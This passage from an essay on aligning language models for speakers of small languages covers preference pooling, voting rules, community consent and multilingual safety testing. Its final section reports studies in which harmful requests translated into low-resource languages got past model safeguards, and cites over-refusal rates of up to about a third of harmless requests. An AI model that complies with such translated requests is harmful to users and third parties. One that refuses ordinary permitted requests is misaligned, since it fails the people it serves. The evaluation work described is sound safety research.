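| The small language only | 0.10 | −2.20 |

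Counted one by one, the 20 judgements reduce A's lead by less than a tenth of a point. If the two languages count equally, B wins, and each judgement from the small language has the weight of 49 from the large one. (A weight of 37 would be enough to tip the result.)

The developer can't tell from the data which row is right, so the choice is an ethical one. Counting every comparison equally gives each language influence according to how many annotators the developer happened to hire in it, so this method is less neutral than it looks. Counting each person equally seems more democratic, but A still wins if the large language has far more speakers. Counting each language equally, as the UN General Assembly does with states, means a few thousand people can change the answers that hundreds of millions receive.

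If the second view means one vote for every user of the model, small languages end up roughly where the first view leaves them. It protects them only if the developer decides beforehand that, for example, only Bodo speakers vote on Bodo answers. The second view therefore depends on a decision about groups, made before any individual's judgement counts.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect in real ratings. They let randomly drawn groups of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups tended to choose models that suited the population better on average but suited non-white people worse, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement.

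### Why not let the model tell the languages apart?

One reply is that developers don't have to pool judgements across languages, because a reward model can in principle learn to score answers differently in each language. They would then not need to decide how much weight to give each language's speakers.

With 20 examples the model will rarely learn this, because they make up only 2% of the training data and fitting them improves the overall result little. A developer can correct for that by giving them more weight. The harder problem is that real preference data would contain twenty different questions, rather than the same pair repeated twenty times. Training then has to find what the chosen answers have in common, which might be deference, length, or a proverb at the end.

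If 1,000 features of an answer have nothing to do with the speakers' reasons, and each is as likely to appear in the rejected answer as in the chosen one, about 21 of them will match at least 15 of the 20 choices by chance. With 100 comparisons, practically none will match 75 or more. A reward model can therefore fit 20 judgements perfectly and still learn to reward features unrelated to the speakers' reasons.

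Nobody seems to have tested exactly this case, but Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. Their method uses a few judgements to label many more pairs of answers. They feed the chosen and rejected answers to a language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then fit a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The probe labels up to 50,000 further pairs that no person has judged, and ordinary preference training follows.

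The experiments used 10 to 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Results began to improve only after about 100 pairs, and the gains shrank after 500. With 500 pairs, the method did about as well as ordinary training on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. At the pace of the Norwegian annotators, 500 judgements would take 25 to 33 hours, which a small community could manage if it wanted to. But the method also needs tens of thousands of unjudged answers in the language, and a model that can process them. The main experiments were in English, with another language model as the judge.

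### Two people, twenty judgements

Even if training worked perfectly, 20 judgements might not show what speakers of the small language want. If 20 different people each make one, and 90% choose B, the standard error of that share (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20}} \approx 0.067$$

That is good enough to be confident that most speakers prefer B. But a project in a small language is more likely to find two willing people, who judge ten pairs each. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the tenth adds less than the first did. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

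$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judgements, m the number each person makes, and ρ the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With n = 20, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is 20/5.5, or about 3.6, and the standard error rises to about 0.16. Two standard errors below 90% is 58%, so the result is only weak evidence of a majority.

Collecting more judgements from the same two people adds little. If each judged 1,000 pairs, the effective sample would still be just under four. The Basque project averaged about eight judgements from each of 1,680 people, which gives an effective sample of nearly 3,000 if the correlation is again 0.5. That correlation is only an illustration, and it would differ between questions of grammar and questions of family duty, but a developer with a fixed budget should clearly recruit more judges rather than collect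 more judgements from each. Similarly, when Kirk and colleagues let groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people choose a model, smaller groups were more likely to pick one that served the population badly.

At the most endangered end of UNESCO's scale, the two judges may be the last two speakers of their language. In that exceptional case, they are the whole population, so the sampling error is zero. But counting their judgements can't determine whether two people should decide how a model speaks to their grandchildren.

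### What voting theory adds

Economists and political theorists have long studied how to turn many people's rankings into one decision, a field called social choice theory. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers face the same problem and should use what the field has learned about whom to ask, how to ask them, and how to combine their answers.

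Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that developers already use a voting rule, whether or not they know it. When judges differ in ways the reward model has no information about, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is in effect its average share of wins against all the other answers, if judges compare every pair equally often.

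Adding a third answer to the family quarrel example shows what this does. Answer A is that the woman should speak plainly to her brother, B is that an uncle could speak to him, and C is that she should let the matter drop. Of 100 speakers, 60 rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share of wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
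| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 0% against B, 40% against A | 20% |

The reward model will score B highest, although 60 of the 100 speakers prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody put first, A wins. The result depends partly on which answers the developer happened to generate, so the narrow range that Zhang and colleagues found in models' answers can distort the counting of speakers' choices as well as the choices themselves.

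The Borda count can help minorities because it favours answers that few people rank low. In this example, it gives 40 people their first choice, and the other 60 lose little. With only two answers, though, it reduces to a simple majority, so the 20 judgements in the pooling example are still outvoted.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that learns several reward models for different preference groups instead of one for everybody, according to the summary by Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*. Training then aims to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In the pooling example, if each group's scores for A and B average zero, the large group scores A at +0.69 and B at −0.69, and the small group scores A at −1.10 and B at +1.10. Always giving A leaves the worst-off group at −1.10, and always giving B leaves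 it at −0.69. Giving each answer half the time leaves both groups at zero, which is the best this rule can do.

The result no longer depends on the size of a group, but it does depend on an arbitrary choice of where each group's scale starts. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding two points to both of the small group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged. But the small group is then no longer the worst off, and the rule always picks A. Anyone who uses the method has to decide when two groups count as equally well off, which can't be determined from comparisons between answers.

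Developers can also keep the disagreement in the training data. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke trained a model to answer value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Five Indonesians had answered each of the 366 Indonesian training questions, and on 72 of them no single answer got the most votes. Training on the majority answer gave an accuracy of 65.1%, and training on all five votes gave 68.9%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the minority votes contained some useful information.

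### Steering a model towards one group

If one model can't please everyone, a developer might train a separate reward model for each group. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for seven countries with PRISM data, starting from a "global" reward model trained on general preferences. They discard the comparisons in which the country's participants and the global model already agree. Of the rest, they give less weight to those in which the two disagree most. When the global model favours the answer that a participant rejected, the weight is

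$$W = e^{-g/\beta}$$

where g is the global model's lead for the rejected answer and β is a setting, usually close to 1.

With an older reward model, average accuracy at predicting a country's choices was 58.6% before training, 62.1% after ordinary training on that country's judgements, and 63.4% with the new method. With a larger model, the three figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and, at best, 63.0%, so the gains are small. Training only on the disagreements, without the weights, lowered the older model's accuracy to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, because a model that learns only what makes Australians unusual, for example, gets most Australian preferences wrong.

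The weighting fits poorly with the second view. In the pooling example, the global model prefers A by 1.30, so a small-language speaker's choice of B would count for about 0.27 of a judgement. Oh and colleagues reason that a large disagreement with the global model is more likely to be a careless mistake or a harmful preference, though they don't assume that the model is correct. This reasoning is sensible when the judges are anonymous crowdworkers. But small-language speakers were asked because they differ from everyone else, and if they mean what they say, the method discounts their judgements more the further they differ.

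Standard alignment may also remove information that a developer would need to steer a model. Galatolo and Beloucif compared models before and after alignment. On standard preference datasets, chosen and rejected answers produced distinguishable patterns of activation even before alignment, and alignment made the difference clearer. They then grouped PRISM's judgements by location and age. The patterns again differed before alignment, but afterwards the difference was much weaker or gone. They describe this as alignment erasing preferences that differ from those it trained on. "Erasing" may be a little strong for evidence from activations in fairly small models, and PRISM's participants are minorities by country rather than language. But if the result holds more widely, a developer who wants to fit a model to a small community should start from a version without the standard alignment.

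Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide the preferences of minorities. They add that all their data was in English, so a reward model for Chile or Mexico may not reflect what people there prefer in Spanish. Such a model is even less likely to reflect what speakers of Mexico's indigenous languages prefer in those languages. Grouping people by language instead of country would help, but speakers of the same language also have different preferences, even apart from dialect. When Kirk and colleagues let only American men choose the model, other Americans tended to be worse off. If the Bodo speakers who volunteer as judges are mostly men who stand to inherit a field, the model will give the woman in Assam their view of her quarrel, and the developer will record it as the preference of Bodo speakers.

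## The third view: the community decides, and may refuse

On the third view, the developer was already wrong to recruit Bodo volunteers without the agreement of anyone entitled to speak for the Bodo. This view holds that a language belongs to a people, much as a burial ground does. A developer can learn which answer a model should give by adding up individual judgements fairly, but the people must first decide whether they want such a model at all.

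The usual way of collecting preferences can't record a refusal. An annotator who thinks a machine shouldn't advise on funerals is still asked to choose between answer A and answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probabilities for A and B add up to one, so rejecting both is not a possible outcome. If she skips the question, the developer loses a record and the reward model learns only from the people who answered, so the strongest objectors are the most likely to be missing from the data.

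One argument for group authority is that a speaker who helps to build a model takes a risk on behalf of everyone else who uses the language. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine (2026) give an example in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*. (The Council is a public body that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia.) Online sellers have offered AI-generated "vocabulary" books for Indigenous languages that are full of false information and credited to authors who don't exist. The paper warns that the harm is greatest where few fluent speakers remain. A learner of French can check an invented word against millions of people, but a learner of a language with six elders may never find out that the word is false, and may teach it to her children.

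The other argument is political. Many of these languages have few speakers because governments suppressed them, in Australia partly by punishing children who spoke them at school. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognizes a right to self-determination, and it would be odd if that right covered schools and land but not language.

### Data for the taking

In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) reports that Indigenous people often react badly to the idea that their languages are "data ready for the taking". One of his examples is a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings of a language with translations. The scientist didn't want the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of sounds, or to meet any speakers, because his experiment assumed that nobody knew anything about the language. Bird objects that this way of working pushes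 aside the people who know the language best.

He includes himself in the criticism, having spent years building software to record and preserve endangered languages. He finds little evidence that documentation has done much to save these languages, and he adds that nobody systematically checks whether language technology improves a language's chances of survival. *Understanding the Gap* (Gessler, Palmer and von der Wense, 2025) reports that documentary linguists hardly use the tools that computer scientists have been making for them for over 20 years. This weakens the usual objection to refusal, that the community is throwing away a chance to keep its language alive.

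When Bird asked two friends in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, about their hopes for their language, they talked about knowledge and children instead. His later essay, *Must NLP be Extractive?*, describes what he tried next at Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people. He once invited a ranger, Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, to do language "work", using a Kunwinjku verb for ceremonial and physical labour. The other rangers burst out laughing, because the two men only drew in notebooks and drank tea.

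Bird had more success when he noticed that locals showed newcomers around, partly to keep them from disturbing sacred sites, and asked to record the tour. The eight recordings total about 100 minutes and follow one path past 18 places, including a pandanus grove and the founder's grave. A senior elder approved the route. Before each tour, Bird went through eight points with the guide, including why he was there, who would hear the recording, what he would pay, that the guide should not disclose secret knowledge, and that the guide could stop at any time. The recordings stay in the community. Much of their content makes sense only to someone standing in the right place, preferably with a local to ask.

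Bird calls this approach relational. Such software should help people learn from each other, and it deliberately leaves gaps so that learners go back to a person. A chatbot that could explain the pandanus grove in full would defeat that purpose. The approach is limited as a template for alignment because 100 minutes of guided tours is too little data to train a reward model, and Bird would not want them used that way.

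The same experience led him to advise developers to work on contact languages, which for him include all their regional varieties. He argues that people in communities like Kabulwarnamyo don't look things up in their own language because they ask an elder. This is persuasive for Kunwinjku but much less so for Bodo, which has schools, a written standard and a place in India's constitution, and so counts as an institutional language by Bird's own distinction.

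If Kunwinjku speakers will mostly address a model in English, the third view gives them a right to decide about the conversations they are least likely to have, those in Kunwinjku, and nobody would give 2,000 people a veto over models in English. They could reasonably ask for a say in how models handle Aboriginal English, though what they would want is not obvious. Kamarrang asked Bird to record a tour in standard Australian English, so that he could give it that way himself, because Aboriginal English carries less prestige.

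### What fieldworkers learned about consent

Documentary linguists, who make lasting records of languages, have been arguing about permission for decades. Dwyer (2006), in *Ethics and practicalities of cooperative fieldwork and analysis*, begins by asking when documentation is appropriate in a particular community and who benefits from it. Austin (2010), in *Communities, ethics and rights in language documentation*, uses Dwyer's classification of consent, in which people can consent in writing, aloud or through a third party. In Indonesia, for example, a village head would normally agree on behalf of the villagers.

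Professional codes deal with both individuals and groups. The Linguistic Society of America's 2009 code lists linguists' duties to the people they record separately from their duties to communities. The 2020 code from AIATSIS, Australia's national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies, gives more weight to the group and makes Indigenous self-determination its first principle. The code from DoBeS, a German programme for documenting endangered languages, covers the archivists and later users of recordings as well as the linguists who make them.

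University ethics boards are less helpful. Good, in *Ethics in language documentation and revitalization*, explains that they work from a medical model, so they look for harm to the individual subject and can miss harm to a community. They also tend to expect anonymity, whereas documentary linguists prefer to name everyone who contributed. Preference datasets usually keep annotators anonymous too, which protects them but prevents a community from finding out who has been speaking for it.

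Consent also has to be ongoing, and Austin recommends discussing it throughout the project rather than relying on a single signature at the start, because people understand a project better as it goes on and may change their minds. Anyone can withdraw, and the linguist must then delete whatever that person contributed if they want it deleted. This is easy enough when the material is on a tape, but much harder once a model has trained on it.

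The hardest cases concern uses that nobody can yet picture. *Informed consent among analog people in a digital world* (Robinson 2009) draws on a year Robinson spent with speakers of Dupaningan Agta, about 1,400 people in the northern Philippines who live by fishing, gathering and hunting. Most could not read, and they had no experience of the internet. She asked whether she might "share the recording with my companions", and they always said yes. Bowern (2007), in *Linguistic Fieldwork*, holds that people who have never used the internet cannot give informed consent to putting material on it. Robinson replies that keeping the material offline for their sake is just as paternalistic, because it also makes the decision for them. She adds that nobody expects speakers to understand relative clauses before a linguist publishes a grammar. She suggests instead asking speakers who may see the material,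 with options ranging from nobody to part of the community, all of it, or everyone.

Her argument works for an archive, because someone who has never seen a website still knows what it means for strangers to hear a story. It works less well for training. Strangers may never see a speaker's choices between answers, but those choices change a model that then advises her neighbours. Asking who may see the material doesn't cover that effect. A line on Bowern's sample consent form comes closer, because it lets speakers ask to be told before anyone uses their material for a new purpose.

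Some material carries restrictions that an outsider would not guess. The linguist Mary Haas collected stories in Mvskoke, a language of Oklahoma and Florida, and years later another linguist, Innes, began preparing them for publication. According to Good, the speakers helping Innes said two of the stories were dangerous for women, and for men without the right background, to read or hear. Haas's papers contained no warning about this, and Innes immediately stopped working on the two stories.

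Many archives now use graded access for such cases. *Essentials of Language Documentation* (Gippert, Himmelmann and Mosel, 2006) refers readers to the system at the Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America, where a depositor can open an item to everyone or restrict it, for example by password. But these grades only control access to the archive's files. A model trained on the two Mvskoke stories could repeat them to any user, so a developer who wants to respect the restriction has to keep them out of the training text.

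### Judging and attacking a model with permission

Czaykowska-Higgins (2009), in *Research Models, Community Engagement, and Linguistic Fieldwork*, contrasts two ways of working. In the older one, linguists do research for other linguists, and the community mostly supplies fluent speakers. In the other, which she calls community-based language research, linguists and communities are active partners. Nearly all preference data is collected in something like the older way, with developers in place of linguists. If developers adopted the fieldworkers' consent rules, the arrangements might look like this.

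| | Preference data | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | Each judge, and a body that the community recognises | The same, and any family or clan whose affairs the prompts touch |
| What they agree to | The topics, the model, and who else may use the records | Who writes the prompts, who reads them, and where they are kept |
| When the developer asks again | Before a new model or a new purpose | Before publishing or sharing any prompts |
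| What follows a withdrawal | Deletion, and no use in later training | Deletion, and a fresh look at whether the tests still suffice |
| What follows a refusal | No training on the community's judgements | No tests, and so no release in that language |

The last cell matters most. Red-teamers ask speakers to write down the worst things people say in their language, and in a village of 50 the person a prompt insults may be the writer's cousin. A community could sensibly decide that it doesn't want such a list to exist. But if the developer releases the model anyway, the community's members get an untested version and are less safe because they refused. The community's permission should therefore cover both testing and release.

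The Council and its co-authors go further, telling companies that community collaborators should own the data and the models entirely. They say consent should be free, prior, informed and continued, and sought again before anyone deploys or distributes a model. As a warning, they cite text-to-speech systems that Meta built for four Indigenous languages of Canada. Meta took the recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing, which distributes spoken Bibles, apparently against that organization's terms of use, and released the systems without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. Meta's researchers reported in their own paper that they had consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers beforehand.

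"No model" is harder to define for a general chatbot than for a speech system built for a named language, because a chatbot can pick up a language from stray web pages without the company intending it. The developer could train the chatbot to reply in the contact language and explain why, but the chatbot would first have to recognise the community's language, and short messages in closely related varieties are easy to confuse. If the company has published the model's parameters, other people can train the language back in. A community can realistically obtain a promise that the developer won't train on its language on purpose, won't advertise support for it, and won't have the model answer in it when the model recognises it.

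A good reason to make refusal the default is that a community can later change its mind, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. Waiting for permission does mean that people who would have found the model useful go without it in the meantime.

The Council and its co-authors also offer communities ten questions to put to technology companies. One is how a company verifies that the speakers it works with have the "mandate and authority" to share or verify what belongs to their community. An open website like the Basque one can't pass that test, because anyone who speaks the language may take part. A company can verify a mandate only if somebody has one, which fieldworkers have often found hard to establish.

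### The lone wolf

By the 2010s, linguists widely regarded collaboration with communities as best practice. It could even be a condition of a research licence or a grant, as *Collaboration or Participant Observation?* notes. Crippen and Robinson (2013), in *In Defense of the Lone Wolf*, thought this had gone too far. A linguist who sets her own questions, pays people properly and treats them with respect does nothing unethical by working alone, they argued. (This Robinson is the one who worked with the Agta, who had little interest in planning a research project and were content with good wages.)

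Crippen is Tlingit, from south-east Alaska, and his account of whom a newcomer there would have to consult is the most useful part of the paper for anyone applying the third view. There are at least ten bodies: a national council, a regional corporation with its own heritage institute, village corporations, tribal and municipal governments, and school programmes. The clans also have their own claims and long-running disputes. Crippen and Robinson describe a linguist who had the support of an elderly speaker and the local schoolteachers, and who had won a grant to work with them. A politician who had been feuding with the teachers then accused the linguist of stealing the language. The elder's family forbade the work, the local hotel refused her a room, and she had to return the money.

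A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the rule for combining these bodies. Suppose each of ten is 90% likely to approve a project, independently of the others. If all ten must agree, the chance of approval is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If the consent of any one body is enough, approval is practically certain, and a developer can approach one body after another until one agrees. The figures are only illustrative, since real bodies influence each other, but "the community consented" could describe either arrangement.

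Bowern and Warner (2015), in *‘Lone Wolves’ and Collaboration*, answered that Crippen and Robinson had caricatured collaboration. They agreed that solo work can be ethical, for example in paid research on a healthy language whose speakers want nothing more from a linguist. But they wrote that outsiders' goals had come first for so long that the balance was still far from even. In some places, researchers have no choice. The Navajo Nation's review board has legal authority over research on Navajo people, and it requires a direct benefit to them, which researchers must come and explain in person. Collaboration need not ruin the science, either. Warner had by then volunteered for 17 years with the Mutsun of California, who wanted to speak their language again, and the database she helped build for them was also used for a doctoral dissertation.

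The two sides ended up fairly close. In *Collaboration*, Robinson and Crippen (2015) welcomed their critics' broad definition of collaboration, which includes involving community members in collecting language data or entering it into a database. But they still thought younger linguists were getting a stronger message, and reported a survey in which 41% of documentary linguists agreed that they must compromise scholarly goals to meet a community's needs.

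That broad definition would work poorly for AI. Under it, a company that paid ten Bodo speakers to tick boxes could say that it had collaborated with the Bodo. Bowern and Warner could define collaboration broadly because a fieldworker usually depends on the people she studies. If they stop turning up, as people at Kabulwarnamyo did before Bird thought of the tours, the research stops. A developer that already has the text, or can collect it from the web, doesn't need the community's cooperation. Communities had considerable practical power to refuse a linguist before any code of ethics gave them the right, but to refuse a developer they would need that right and some means of enforcing it.

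### When the community refuses its own members

Some of the clearest cases of community control are also uncomfortable. Good describes how the linguist Debenport studied Tiwa in New Mexico under rules so strict that she blacked out the Tiwa words in her published examples and left only the English. In 2009 a tribal leader decided that nobody should write the language any more, and materials from the community's own language programme were confiscated. The people who had built the programme accepted the decision, but Debenport, who called them dear friends, described the experience as painful for them.

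In Alice Springs, a school council invited the linguist Wilkins to work on Arrernte under its control. When Arrernte speakers from outside the town asked for his help, the council barred him from giving it. He had assumed that the community was everyone who spoke the language, but the council disagreed. Bird, who wants communities in charge, concedes that "No community speaks with a single voice" and that outsiders can ally themselves with a faction or a gatekeeper without realising it.

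Not every community believes that a language belongs to a people. In Lower Fungom, a rural part of Cameroon, Good and a colleague found that speaking a village's language signals political membership in that village. If the village's families part ways, they are expected to take up other languages, and no one has to treat the old one as a heritage to protect. In *‘Community’ collaboration in Africa*, Good also questioned whether models of collaboration from the Americas and Australia suit other places. *Relatively Ethical* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion from fieldwork in Alaska and Indonesia. The Council's guidance comes from British Columbia, where First Nations have governments that can answer a letter from a company, but speakers of many other languages have no comparable body.

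Political philosophers have argued about group authority more generally. The best-known defence is Will Kymlicka's, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people need a culture, including a language, to have meaningful options, and that members of a minority can lose their culture through decisions the majority makes without noticing. He concludes that liberals should accept some rights for groups. He defends "external protections", which shield a group from the decisions of the wider society, but generally rejects "internal restrictions", by which a group limits the freedom of its own members.

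Much of what communities have asked of AI companies is what Kymlicka calls external protection. When First Nations tell Meta not to use their recordings, no member loses any significant freedom. A veto on the model itself is harder to classify, because it keeps the company out but also keeps the tool from any member who wants it. The veto is therefore both an external protection and an internal restriction, the two kinds of claim Kymlicka meant to separate.

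Susan Moller Okin's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) raised the further problem that group rights can strengthen the men who already speak for the group. Much of what cultures pass on concerns marriage, the household and inheritance. In many cultures men control these matters in private, through fathers and custom, so a test for formal restrictions will miss that control. Okin wanted women fully represented in any negotiation over group rights, especially young women, since older women often have a stake in the existing order.

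This matters for community consent to AI because fieldworkers usually approach elders, councils and village heads. They have good reasons to do so, but these people are seldom young women. Even Bird's project, among the most careful of its kind, produced seven tours by men and one by a woman. Suppose an association of Bodo elders approves a chatbot on condition that it refers every quarrel over land to the family's senior men. The association's consent may be free, prior, informed and continued, yet the woman in Assam may have had no part in it.

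It doesn't follow that the community should have no authority, because when the community doesn't decide, a company usually does, rather than the woman herself. Kymlicka's and Okin's arguments suggest that a community's claim is strongest over what goes into a model, such as recordings of its elders, stories that only some people may hear, and the voices of its dead. Its claim is much weaker over what an adult member may ask in her own language and what she may hear in reply. A community could then refuse to supply its judgements, and forbid a company to present a model as speaking for it, while still letting anyone use a model that already writes the language.

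Defenders of a stronger veto can reply that a member who wants a chatbot can use one in the contact language. That is true for many people, and it makes the veto fairly mild. The woman in Assam could probably ask her question in Assamese. Her grandmother could not if she speaks only Bodo, and she is also the person a bad Bodo model would be most likely to mislead.

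## Does safety training in English protect speakers of other languages?

The first view calls for the same standards in every language. Those standards most need to protect the grandmother who speaks only Bodo, and they can do so only if safeguards carry over from English. Early tests suggested that they didn't. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a 2023 experiment in which harmful English requests got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, and less than 15% of the time when translated into high-resource ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer results are much more mixed.

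Weak safeguards in a small language help people who seek dangerous instructions, but they also expose speakers to dangerous answers to ordinary questions about medicine or money. Nearly all the experiments use harmful requests, so there is far more evidence about misuse than about the safety of speakers who ask ordinary questions.

*Relic* reports an example in which reward models scored an unsafe Bodo answer above a safe one. Training a language model with reward models like these would make unsafe answers more likely in Bodo, possibly while making the model safer in English. One example doesn't show how often reward models make this error.

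### Sixty languages, no single pattern

The widest recent test is MSafeTemp, released in October 2026 with *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). Language models turned 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public English test set, into more than 200,000 requests in 60 languages. Some are translations, some mention local groups or events, and some are harmless requests in similar wording. Another language model decided which of the tested models' answers were unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refused.

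| Model | Attack success, original English | Attack success, translated (average) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Testing Olmo only in English would have made it look perfectly safe. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, stayed below 1% in every language except Zulu, where it reached 1.2%. Meta's Llama 3.3 did worse in English than its average in the other languages.

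Part of the gap comes from rewording, since Llama's rate was 8.0% on English requests that had gone through the same rewriting as the translations. Rates also varied widely between languages. Llama did worse than 8.0% in 15 of the other 59 languages, including Yoruba (16.0%), Nepali (15.7%) and Bengali (14.0%), while languages such as Dutch (0.4%) and Spanish (0.5%) brought the average down a lot. The amount of text in a language is a poor guide to its rate. Olmo's rate was 24.4% in Greek and 21.9% in Hungarian, both state languages with plenty of writing, but 13.3% in Welsh.

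GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, looks as safe as Qwen3.5, but it also refused almost a third of the requests labeled harmless. The true rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower, because some of those requests may have been harmful. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages checked a sample and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about the rest or skipped them. Even if 19% of all the requests labeled harmless were actually harmful and GPT-OSS refused every one, it still refused about 16% of the others.

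Comparing the two measures language by language suggests that a model's general tendency to refuse often changes with the language. Olmo was more compliant in Irish than in English, with both harmless and harmful requests. It refused 11.7% of harmless requests in English but 0.5% in Irish, where it also gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the harmful ones. Llama, by contrast, refused 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch and 0.7% in English.

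The only languages of the Caucasus among the 60 are Georgian and Armenian, each the official language of a state. The list omits all the languages of Dagestan, as well as Bodo and Kunwinjku. It includes Basque and Belarusian, both vulnerable, and Irish and Welsh, which have long been losing ground to English. The table gives attack success rates for translated requests and, for comparison, reworded English requests.

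| Language | Olmo | Llama | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Georgian | 10.3% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Armenian | 9.3% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Basque | 18.2% | 5.7% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Belarusian | 19.2% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Irish | 14.9% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Welsh | 13.3% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

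For speakers of these languages, the choice of model seems to matter more than the language they write in. But no speakers of Georgian, Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Irish or Welsh took part in the human check, which covered the requests but not the models' answers.

The averages are also less reassuring when someone is determined to misuse a model, because that person needs only one unsafe answer. Each HarmBench request has roughly 870 translated versions. Olmo and Llama answered at least one version of every request unsafely, and Qwen3.5 did so for 42% of requests.

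### What the model didn't understand

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* tries to separate safe behaviour from failure to understand. The researchers gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with much English vocabulary. Two native speakers of each language then scored a sample of the answers for harm, helpfulness and whether the model had understood.

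Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English requests, the highest rate of any model, while Aya 101 and two Llama models refused none of the Yoruba ones. The largest drop within a single model was GPT-4o Mini's, from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba. The table gives the English figure before the Yoruba one. Its last column divides harmful answers by requests understood, as a rough correction for poor comprehension.

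| Model | Refused | Harmful answers | Understood | Harmful ÷ understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% / 55% | 13% / 6% | 98% / 92% | 13% / 7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% / 1% | 18% / 41% | 50% / 72% | 36% / 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% / 0% | 16% / 31% | 74% / 31% | 22% / 100% |
| Aya 101 | 5% / 0% | 60% / 25% | 68% / 28% | 88% / 89% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% / 1% | 13% / 1% | 99% / 8% | 13% / 13% |
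| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% / 0% | 34% / 11% | 82% / 8% | 41% / over 100% |

Relative to the number of requests it understood, Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, was as unsafe in Yoruba as in English. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba, but it also understood far fewer of the Yoruba requests. Llama 3.3 gave about twice as many harmful answers in Yoruba as in English, even though it understood less than half as much. Some of the replies that made models look safe just repeated the user's request word for word or were stock phrases about something unrelated.

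The correction isn't very reliable. Each percentage is based on about 120 answers, so the 13% for Qwen3 in Yoruba amounts to one harmful answer out of ten requests understood. The annotators scored harm and understanding separately, so Llama 3.1 can come out above 100%. They also seem to have marked some curt refusals as "not understood", since they scored GPT-4o Mini as understanding only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe.

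Pidgin gives cleaner evidence because most of the models could understand it. Qwen3 understood 87% of the requests in Pidgin, not far below its 99% in English, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Poor comprehension can't explain that increase. Gemini's rate hardly changed (12% in Pidgin), so safety doesn't inevitably drop.

All six models were more than a year old when the study came out, and Aya 101 and GPT-4o Mini dated from 2024, so the figures don't show how the best current systems perform. Of the six, only Llama 3.3 also appears in the MSafeTemp results above, and it did badly in Yoruba there too. The newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had much lower attack success rates in Yoruba, 4.1% and 0.7%.

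But MSafeTemp doesn't measure whether a model understands the request. A model that answered every Yoruba request with the same unrelated sentence would get a perfect score on both measures, because it would never comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Qwen3.5's results in Yoruba may well be genuine, but a Yoruba speaker would have to read the answers to confirm that.

### Why a refusal might not carry over

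*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) looks for an explanation inside small open models of seven to eight billion parameters. It covers Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

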